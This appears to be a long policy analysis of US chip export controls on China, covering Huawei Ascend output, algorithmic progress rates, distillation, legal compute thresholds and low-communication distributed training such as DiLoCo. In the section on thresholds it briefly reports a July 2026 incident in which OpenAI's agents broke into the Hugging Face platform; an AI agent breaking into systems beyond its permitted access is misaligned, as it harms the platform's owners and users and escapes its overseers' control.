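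On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. It released the code and some results from two hours of operation, which TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes. Users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first word of an answer, and the text then arrived at about 138 tokens, or word fragments, a second. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system had already processed 97.2 per cent of the input for earlier requests and could reuse the results, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request.

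This is good evidence that the 950DT, the version with HBM, is available in usable numbers on roughly the schedule Epoch expected. It also shows that a leading developer can run a commercial service on it. DeepSeek did not publish how many of the chips it uses or what share of its traffic they carry, so its statement is of little help in estimating Huawei's output.

### Running models and training them

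Huawei's Ascend chips are better suited to serving models than to training them. Each copy of a finished model runs on a modest number of chips, so a faulty chip affects only that copy. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and keep exchanging results, so a slow link or a failure holds up all of them. The software that coordinates the chips is the weakest part of Huawei's system. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

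Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends, against 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack, and its next system will join 8,192. At that size, the speed of a connection depends on how far apart two chips are, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this reduces performance.

One sign of progress is that Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. That would have been ample hardware, since DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia chips, so the doubt is about software. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028, while Epoch thinks it is still years behind Nvidia's. The R2 failure supports Epoch's view, but it predates most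 of DeepSeek's work on Ascend software. A successful frontier-scale training run on Ascends, with published details, would settle much of this disagreement.

*昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (中财网, 2026), a summary of Chinese brokerage research, describes companies moving inference to Ascend chips and keeping their Nvidia chips for training. Most AI compute goes to inference, so using the weaker Ascends there frees the stronger Nvidia chips. This works for as long as the Nvidia chips last, which makes the chips that were smuggled in, or bought while sales were legal, more valuable than their share of the total suggests.

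### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could not buy elsewhere, which subsidies could not do. SMIC's results fit this argument. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC's revenue rose 36 per cent in a year and its profit nearly tripled, while it ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity and raised prices. Huawei has put off selling its Ascend chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

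Profits are a poor measure of the effect, however, because AI demand has lifted chipmakers everywhere. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier. Zhang (2026) links results like this to American controls in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, but CXMT's chief executive credited greater capacity and higher prices in a memory shortage that began in 2025.

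Records of government investment go back further. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. These were increases of 47 and then 69 per cent, so spending sped up after the 2022 controls, though not dramatically. The best evidence for a direct effect comes from packaging. Huawei plans to stack logic dies vertically because it cannot print finer ones, and most of the tools for stacking are free of export controls. China's share of sales rose from 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter at Besi, the leading maker of one such tool. Huawei does not expect to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030.

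Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is much older than the chip rules. Beijing adopted its goal for the chip industry in 2014, and its resistance to purchases of the H20 and H200 suggests that it would protect domestic chipmakers under any American policy. But 2022 is too late a starting point for judging the effect of American restrictions. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), a commentary, traces the change in Chinese companies' attitudes to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Private buyers, unlike the government, mostly wanted Nvidia chips until they could no longer count on getting them.

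Two tests could separate the explanations. Analysts could compare physical output, such as wafers and working memory stacks, across production stages that came under control on different dates or never did. If controls spur production, growth should pick up at each controlled stage after its date and not elsewhere. Analysts could also watch what buyers do when a control is relaxed. If H200s arrived freely and companies such as Alibaba cut their orders for Ascends, the controls must have been supporting demand. If the orders held up, Beijing's policy would be the better explanation. Nobody has been able to run this second test, because Beijing's discouragement kept the H200s out. Industry observers quoted by Ma (2026) in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, another *Global Times* article, expect the shift to domestic chips to continue whether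 Washington tightens or relaxes its controls.

Even if export controls greatly increased the country's own chip production, the gain would be small compared with the imports China has lost. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If the controls caused half of Huawei's production this year, they added about 440,000 H100-equivalents, half of what the licensing cap on H200s would have let in. The gain could exceed the lost imports around 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as fast as in Epoch's optimistic case, so the critics' argument is much stronger against a control that has to last ten years than against one that has to last three.

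## Measuring how far better methods replace chips

Besides getting more compute through smuggling, renting or domestic production, a restricted developer can use better methods to reach the same capability with less compute. This improvement in methods, called algorithmic progress, includes new model designs and training procedures, and most published estimates also count better training data. Chip controls cannot stop it from spreading, because much of it appears in public papers and some of the rest moves with researchers who change jobs.

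Analysts measure gains from better methods in effective compute, which is the compute a training run uses multiplied by how many times more efficient methods have become since some starting date. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. A developer with a tenth of the chips it needs to train a model can wait until methods are ten times as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, the wait is log 10 / log r years, which is about 25 months when r is 3 and 15 months when r is 6.

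The length of a delay depends heavily on r, which nobody knows well. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's survey of the evidence, found estimates whose error bars together span 1.1 to 300 times a year.

### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler way is to choose a level of capability, list the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to their compute over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The paper takes compute figures from Epoch's database and capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median fall in compute across capability levels is 16-fold a year, and an average that weights the levels by judgement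 is almost 60-fold.

These lines are based on few models, and the rates at individual levels range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute, but methods don't improve that much in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 lowers the average to 44-fold and does not change the median. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

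Comparing models from one company avoids setting an efficient developer beside a wasteful one. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, a gain in training efficiency of roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. It costs about as much per word as the old one and uses many more words. Some of the compute saved in training is therefore used up when people run the model, which matters to a developer short of chips.

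The second way is statistical. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and that better methods move the whole line up. They estimate the line's slope by comparing models from the same family, which share methods but differ in size. They attribute the improvement over time that compute doesn't explain to better methods.

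If, for example, ten times the compute adds 0.5 points of capability, and models of equal size gain 0.4 points a year, a year of better methods is worth 10^(0.4/0.5), or about 6.3 times the compute. If ten times the compute adds only 0.35 points, the same year is worth about 14 times. Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold, but MIRI objects that they measured how much capability compute adds from just twelve models in three of Meta's Llama families. Ho and colleagues also tried drawing lines through the most efficient models, which gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold with a median of about 10-fold, and they judged this method less reliable.

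The older, threefold figure comes from a 2024 study, also led by Ho, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists it alongside a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling prices of open models. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training, the later stage, in which developers teach the model to solve problems and follow instructions.

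| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait to make up a tenfold shortage | Compute in two years for what takes 10^26 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 12 months (7 to 40) | 10^24 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
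| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

MIRI's rates measure how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. They reflect the most efficient developer in the sample at each date, and a restricted company will often be less efficient. So 7 to 10 months is close to the shortest plausible wait after a tenfold shortage. Sixfold is a better central figure for the progress that everyone shares, but it is very uncertain, as Epoch's wide interval shows.

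### What experiments find

All the rates in the table come from comparing finished models, which differ in many ways at once. Controlled experiments give lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave the same gain as 12 times the compute, and better recipes gave the same gain as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44 times the compute, or a little under twofold a year.

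Part of the difference is real progress that these small experiments leave out, including post-training, distillation from stronger models, and methods that help only in large runs. Another part may reflect developers increasingly training for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, rather than real progress. Epoch thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, since some of the improvement carries over to other work.

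Patel and Han doubt that their split between data and recipes holds for big models. Filtering out poor text helps a small model a great deal because it has little capacity, while a very large one can learn almost anything useful. They think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, by preventing the numerical failures and memory shortages that stop training at scale. A restricted developer gains less from that kind of progress because it has fewer chips to use.

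### The leader uses the same methods

The waits in the table are for a level of capability that exists today. By the time the restricted developer reaches it, the leader will have moved on, using the same methods on more chips. If both have identical methods and the leader always has ten times the compute, the leader's effective compute stays ten times as large, however fast methods improve. If methods improve sixfold a year and chip stocks stay constant, the restricted developer is always 15 months behind. Faster progress shortens this lag but doesn't narrow the difference in capability at any given moment.

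If both developers also triple their compute every year, the lag falls to under 10 months, because effective compute then grows 18-fold a year. If only the leader triples its compute, the restricted developer still needs 15 months to reach the leader's present level, but it needs about 35 months to reach the level the leader will attain a year from now, a lag of 23 months. Each further year in which only the leader triples its compute adds about seven months to the lag.

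A growing lag keeps a rival behind, but it doesn't stop small groups from reaching a fixed capability, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. At 35 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours, or $160 million at $2 an hour. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, the same capability would cost about $4.5 million after two years, even if chip prices stayed the same.

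The leader may also have better methods than its rivals. AP (2026) reported that METR's assessment of Anthropic found the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic does not publish most of what it learns. If the leader's methods improve sixfold a year and the follower's fourfold, the gap in effective compute widens by half each year with no change in chips.

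### Finding new methods also takes chips

Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so chip controls slow the discovery of the methods that might compensate for them. The CES model described earlier gives a rough estimate of this effect. With an elasticity of 1 and a weight on compute of 0.45, a developer with a tenth of its research compute keeps 35 per cent of its research output. If it had to find every improvement itself, its rate of improvement would drop from sixfold a year to about 1.9-fold, and making up the tenfold shortage would take three and a half years instead of 15 months. A real developer falls between those figures, depending on how much it can copy.

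In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study time horizons, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and assume that spending on compute also drives better methods. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, their model implies that growth in one is proportional to growth in the other. A lasting cut in compute growth would then slow capability growth by the same proportion, and better methods would not make up for it. This result depends on the assumption that better methods come from compute, and six years of compute and time horizons rising together cannot establish which caused the other.

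How much compute a better method saves also depends on the kind of method. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help about equally at any size, from compute-dependent ones, which help a great deal in large training runs but help little or do harm in small ones. Its experiments tested several of each by training small language models at two sizes. The compute-independent advances together cut the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had little net effect at the larger size.

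They estimate from published results that switching to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was equivalent to using 20 to 50 times as much compute. Their estimate is about 7 times for mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few for each word. They class both as compute-dependent, so small runs miss the largest gains on their list.

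In an experiment Epoch describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. At that rate, the gain grows about 2.6 times for every tenfold increase in compute. With transformers, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall as far behind in capability as one with a twenty-sixth would have with LSTMs. The experiment's runs were many orders of magnitude smaller than commercial ones, so the rate at commercial scale is a guess.

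Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suspects that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, at close to the scale they already use. Chinese developers also train models at well above the scale where the main compute-dependent methods start to help. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that mixture of experts gives the largest gains above about 10^23 FLOP, and DeepSeek used the technique in a run more than thirty times that size. A developer limited by chip controls to runs of 10^25 FLOP can still use these methods, but benefits less from them.

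In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. By his estimates, about half would have been possible under a cap of either eight H100s or the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

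Counting innovations treats them as equal, and the half that needed more compute than the cap allows may contain most of the value. Barnett also found that the compute used to develop the more demanding innovations doubled every year. Still, his caps are thousands of times tighter than anything export controls have achieved. Chinese laboratories can run almost any single experiment on his list, but their chip shortage limits how many they can run at once.

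### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's V3 became the standard example of better methods replacing chips. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed no better than V3, according to Sanderson and colleagues. The H800 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so V3 used about an eleventh as much compute as Llama.

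An elevenfold gain in five months would be more than 300-fold in a year, far above any credible rate of progress. Llama was an expensive model to match because Meta had chosen a standard design over mixture of experts to keep training stable, so the most efficient American models are a better comparison. In January 2025 Amodei argued that V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was about what the normal trend predicted. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). V3's chip-hours cost $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 each. On those figures, V3 was several times cheaper to train than a somewhat better American model.

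The $5.6 million also leaves out most of what DeepSeek spent. The company said the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research or failed and exploratory experiments. It is also based on the price of renting chips, although DeepSeek owned its cluster. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent more than a billion dollars on servers. If that is right, the final run used about 4 per cent of the company's chips for two months. V3 is good evidence that a developer under export controls can train a strong model with little compute, but weak evidence that it could have developed the training methods with so little.

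DeepSeek's founder did not think better methods had solved the company's chip problem. He said money had never been the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### Distillation

V3's training data is also disputed. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In this technique, called distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) answers many questions, and the developer trains a weaker model (the student) to produce similar answers. If the developer controls the teacher, the student can also learn from the probability that the teacher assigned to every possible next word, which carries more information than the answer alone. A developer who only buys access to the teacher usually has to work from the text of its answers.

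Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of an existing "teacher" model, can save a very large share of training compute. Epoch cites DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 per cent of its training compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute Google used to train BERT. Distillation on its own therefore helps a developer catch up with the teacher but does little to help it build a better model, and it works only if the developer has access to the teacher's outputs.

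On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have closed some of the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

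The published rates give a rough upper limit on how much distillation helps developers catch up. At the shared rate of sixfold a year, a developer makes up a tenfold shortage in 15 months, while at MIRI's catch-up rates it takes 7 to 10 months. Following a leader therefore saves about five to nine months. Distillation accounts for some of that saving, as do copying published methods, knowing in advance which approaches work, and training for benchmarks. The subtraction is crude because the two rates come from different methods, but it makes it unlikely that distillation alone explains most of the catching up.

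A comparison by Ho and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They left out models known to be distilled, and got similar results when they put them back. The test is imperfect because developers seldom disclose distillation, so some of the models they kept were probably distilled too. An American company could settle part of the question by publishing how many of its outputs suspected distillers collected, and from which models.

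### How much compute frontier models now use

Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess the training compute of most leading models. The first broad disclosure came on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post responding to an OpenAI proposal for pacing AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figures include post-training, according to a colleague's reply relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

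Early in 2025 Anthropic told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Nearly two years later, most of those newer models were still below 10^26 FLOP, yet far more capable. Kaplan's data suggest one reason. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) recounts that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, so estimates of algorithmic progress based only on pretraining leave it out entirely.

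Progress in pretraining has sped up as well. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used results OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that their prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Broader measures of capability sped up much less. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the pretraining speedup happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the larger clusters it had built in the meantime. If so, the rate over those months is a poor guide to the next few years, and estimates of a delay should use a longer period.

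Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP. He puts Fable 5 at about 3 × 10^26 and thinks methods that arrived later in 2026 would cut the compute needed to about 10^26. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Kaplan's disclosure changes what chip controls can be expected to do. At 35 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 37,000 H100s for three months, or 2 per cent of the compute in China at the end of 2025. Several Chinese companies could probably assemble that much, but they could not match most of Anthropic's 2026 models because they lacked Anthropic's methods and data and had less compute for the experiments that produce them. Controls can still slow those experiments and limit how many users a Chinese company can serve. But if the methods leaked, chip controls would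 not prevent Chinese developers from training models of that size.

### Thresholds that stand still

Compute thresholds in law lose coverage at the same rates. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP entered into force in August 2024. Matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP then would take about 8 × 10^23 now if methods improved threefold a year, and about 1.5 × 10^23 if they improved sixfold. The EU's rules still cover the largest new models, but a company that matches a 2024 model today can stay well below the threshold. The European Commission can change the number without a new law.

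California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP has become outdated faster, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes its training is more efficient and more of its models fall between the two thresholds.

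David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP could burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the cutoff is about a hundred times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, put many leading models within ten times of the cutoff. Sacks's concern about small developers is still fair, and Anthropic's proposal partly addresses it by applying only to large developers. But lowering the cutoff tenfold is a one-off correction, which restores about 15 months of lost coverage if methods become six times as efficient each year, or 25 months if they become three times as efficient.

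Controls on access to chips become less effective in the same way. Under the November 2026 rental rule, a tenant just below the licensing threshold would need twelve years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If methods improve sixfold a year, matching the capability that such a run produces today will take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2028, and the tenant could finish in four months without anyone needing a licence.

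## Testing whether training can be spread over many sites

Spreading a training run over several sites lets a developer use chips in different places. A company that cannot get a gigawatt of power at one site might get 300 megawatts at each of four, and a group of volunteers might pool chips that none of them could afford alone. Unlike better training methods, spreading doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, and it usually gets a little less work out of each one. It therefore helps developers limited by power or the cost of a large cluster, but does little for a company that is short of chips.

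### Why training usually happens in one place

Developers train a model in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how every weight should change to predict that batch better, and update the weights. When several groups of chips share the work, each group holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then average their proposed changes so that every copy stays identical. This method, called data parallelism, requires an exchange of data about as large as the model at every step.

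For a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, the exchange is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. If a step takes ten seconds, each group needs a connection of about 112 gigabits a second to send its changes before the next step ends, and the same again to receive everyone else's. A typical home connection uploads about 0.06 gigabits a second, so a single exchange would take more than five hours. Exchanging less often reduces the speed required:

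| Steps between exchanges | Time between exchanges | Speed needed (gigabits a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 112 |
| 30 | 5 minutes | 3.7 |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 1.1 |
| 500 | 83 minutes | 0.2 |

These speeds assume that the chips keep computing during the exchange. If they have to wait for it, the connection must be much faster.

Developers also have to divide a large model among many chips, because no single chip can hold it, and those chips exchange partial results many times within each training step. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta keeps the heaviest traffic inside one zone of a building and sends only the data-parallel updates between buildings. Traffic between buildings is about 11 per cent of the total.

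### Joining a few very large data centres

A rich company can pay for faster connections and keep exchanging updates between sites at every training step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a design for a 10-gigawatt run, more power than the largest American power plant can supply. It places data centres near 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The network would hold about 3.7 million chips and could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

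In this design, each training step takes about 4.8 seconds to compute. Sending the changes to the model's 72 trillion weights between sites takes about 200 milliseconds over links that carry 6 million gigabits a second, plus 24 milliseconds for light to travel the length of the fibre. The exchange therefore takes less than 5 per cent as long as the computation, so the run would last at most five days longer even if every chip sat idle during each exchange. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $90 billion for the buildings.

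The result depends heavily on batch size. A step lasts 4.8 seconds because each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, about 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used to train V3. Epoch extrapolated from published work on smaller runs to estimate the size beyond which a larger batch adds little. With DeepSeek's batch size, a step would take under 0.3 seconds, and the exchanges between sites could lengthen the run by up to 80 per cent. More fibre would remove much of that delay, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time would remain.

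Epoch expected companies to prefer single campuses as long as they could find the power, because long links can fail, each state has its own permits, and a future training method might need more communication than the links can carry. It thought companies would choose to spread a training run over several sites mainly when the run needed more than 10 gigawatts.

Companies have begun linking sites well below that size. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and it owns three sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs and Omaha, according to SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, then trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several. Li and colleagues write that limits on power and the grid are now pushing Meta to spread runs over regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart. They tested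 training at such distances by connecting clusters through up to 500 kilometres of spooled fibre. Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Microsoft has gone furthest in building linked data centres. In November 2025 it announced that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone holds 769,000 H100-equivalents, or about two-fifths of China's total AI compute at the end of 2025. Microsoft and others have spent heavily on the connections between sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as putting Microsoft's contracts with fibre companies at more than $10 billion.

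There is strong evidence that training can be spread across buildings tens of kilometres apart, because Meta did it in production. The evidence for longer distances is weaker. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among the training work the network serves, and these need far less communication than pretraining. So the "one job" may not be a single pretraining run that exchanges updates between Wisconsin and Atlanta at every step.

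Enforcers can find these networks about as easily as single campuses, because the networks need dedicated fibre and very large buildings, and only a few companies can afford them. A rule that adds linked data centres together, as the November 2026 rental rule does, can also treat each network as one site.

### Exchanging updates less often

A developer without dedicated fibre has to send less data. Low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally, makes this possible but changes the result of training. Meta avoids such approximations in production because they would complicate its model developers' work. The best-known version is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, a way of training a model on data that stays on many people's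 devices. DiLoCo works as follows:

1. Every group starts with the same model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each group trains alone for a fixed number of steps, from a few dozen to several hundred.
3. Each group compares its model with the one it started from and records how far every weight has moved.
4. The groups average these movements and use the average to update the shared model, adding some momentum from earlier rounds.
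5. Every group loads the new shared model and starts again.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and one group moves it to 1.06 while another moves it to 1.02. Plain averaging would set it to 1.04. If earlier rounds had also pushed the weight upwards, DiLoCo's momentum would move it a little further. DeepMind's researchers found that this produced much better models than plain averaging. Groups could train alone for up to 500 steps, which cuts traffic 500-fold, with little loss of quality.

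Later versions also compress what the groups send. They store each change with fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. SparseLoCo, a method from the company Covenant AI, sends 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduces the data from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges one part of the model at a time while the chips keep working, so the connection carries data steadily instead of in occasional bursts.

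All the groups in these versions still have to keep pace with one another, so a single broken group can hold up the rest. Skipping the exchange is risky because the exchange stops the copies of the model from drifting apart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) proposes approximate exchanges that keep the copies close without making them identical. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) uses a central coordinator that waits briefly, combines the updates from whichever groups are ready, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that fails can catch up and rejoin.

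Google tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. With eight independent groups, the cluster spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that could continue on the surviving chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), which announced the method, instead compares the 88 per cent with 27 per cent, the figure for ordinary training that cannot continue on fewer chips.

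In Google's simulation of training across eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Douillard says existing links between data centres can provide that speed.

### What is lost as groups multiply

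Groups that train alone pull the model in different directions, and averaging discards some of what each has learned. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws on a Google study of DiLoCo to estimate how much is lost. Going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continues, the factor grows by about 15 per cent each time the number of groups doubles, reaching 1.8 at 20 groups and, by a long extrapolation, six at 10,000.

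When methods improve sixfold a year, a developer can make up a 1.5-fold loss in under three months and a sixfold loss in a year. These losses are small compared with the loss from having a tenth of the leader's chips. A company with enough chips in eight places would therefore lose little by training across all eight.

Google's newer results suggest that the loss may be smaller still. Models with up to 9 billion weights, trained by eight groups, matched ordinarily trained models on benchmarks, and the method did relatively better as models grew. But the benchmarks may be too noisy to reveal a modest loss. In one set of tests, the average score on image tasks for ordinary training varied by almost a point between runs that differed only in their simulated failures. It is also uncertain whether the trend continues to frontier models, which are many times larger.

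### Training over the ordinary internet

Several small companies have used low-communication methods to train models on chips that belong to many owners. The table compares three of their models with Llama 2, which Meta trained in the ordinary way in 2023. The FLOP figures are estimates, calculated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing earns 25 per cent. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) measured them all with the same procedure in *Covenant-72B*.

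| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (one cluster) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

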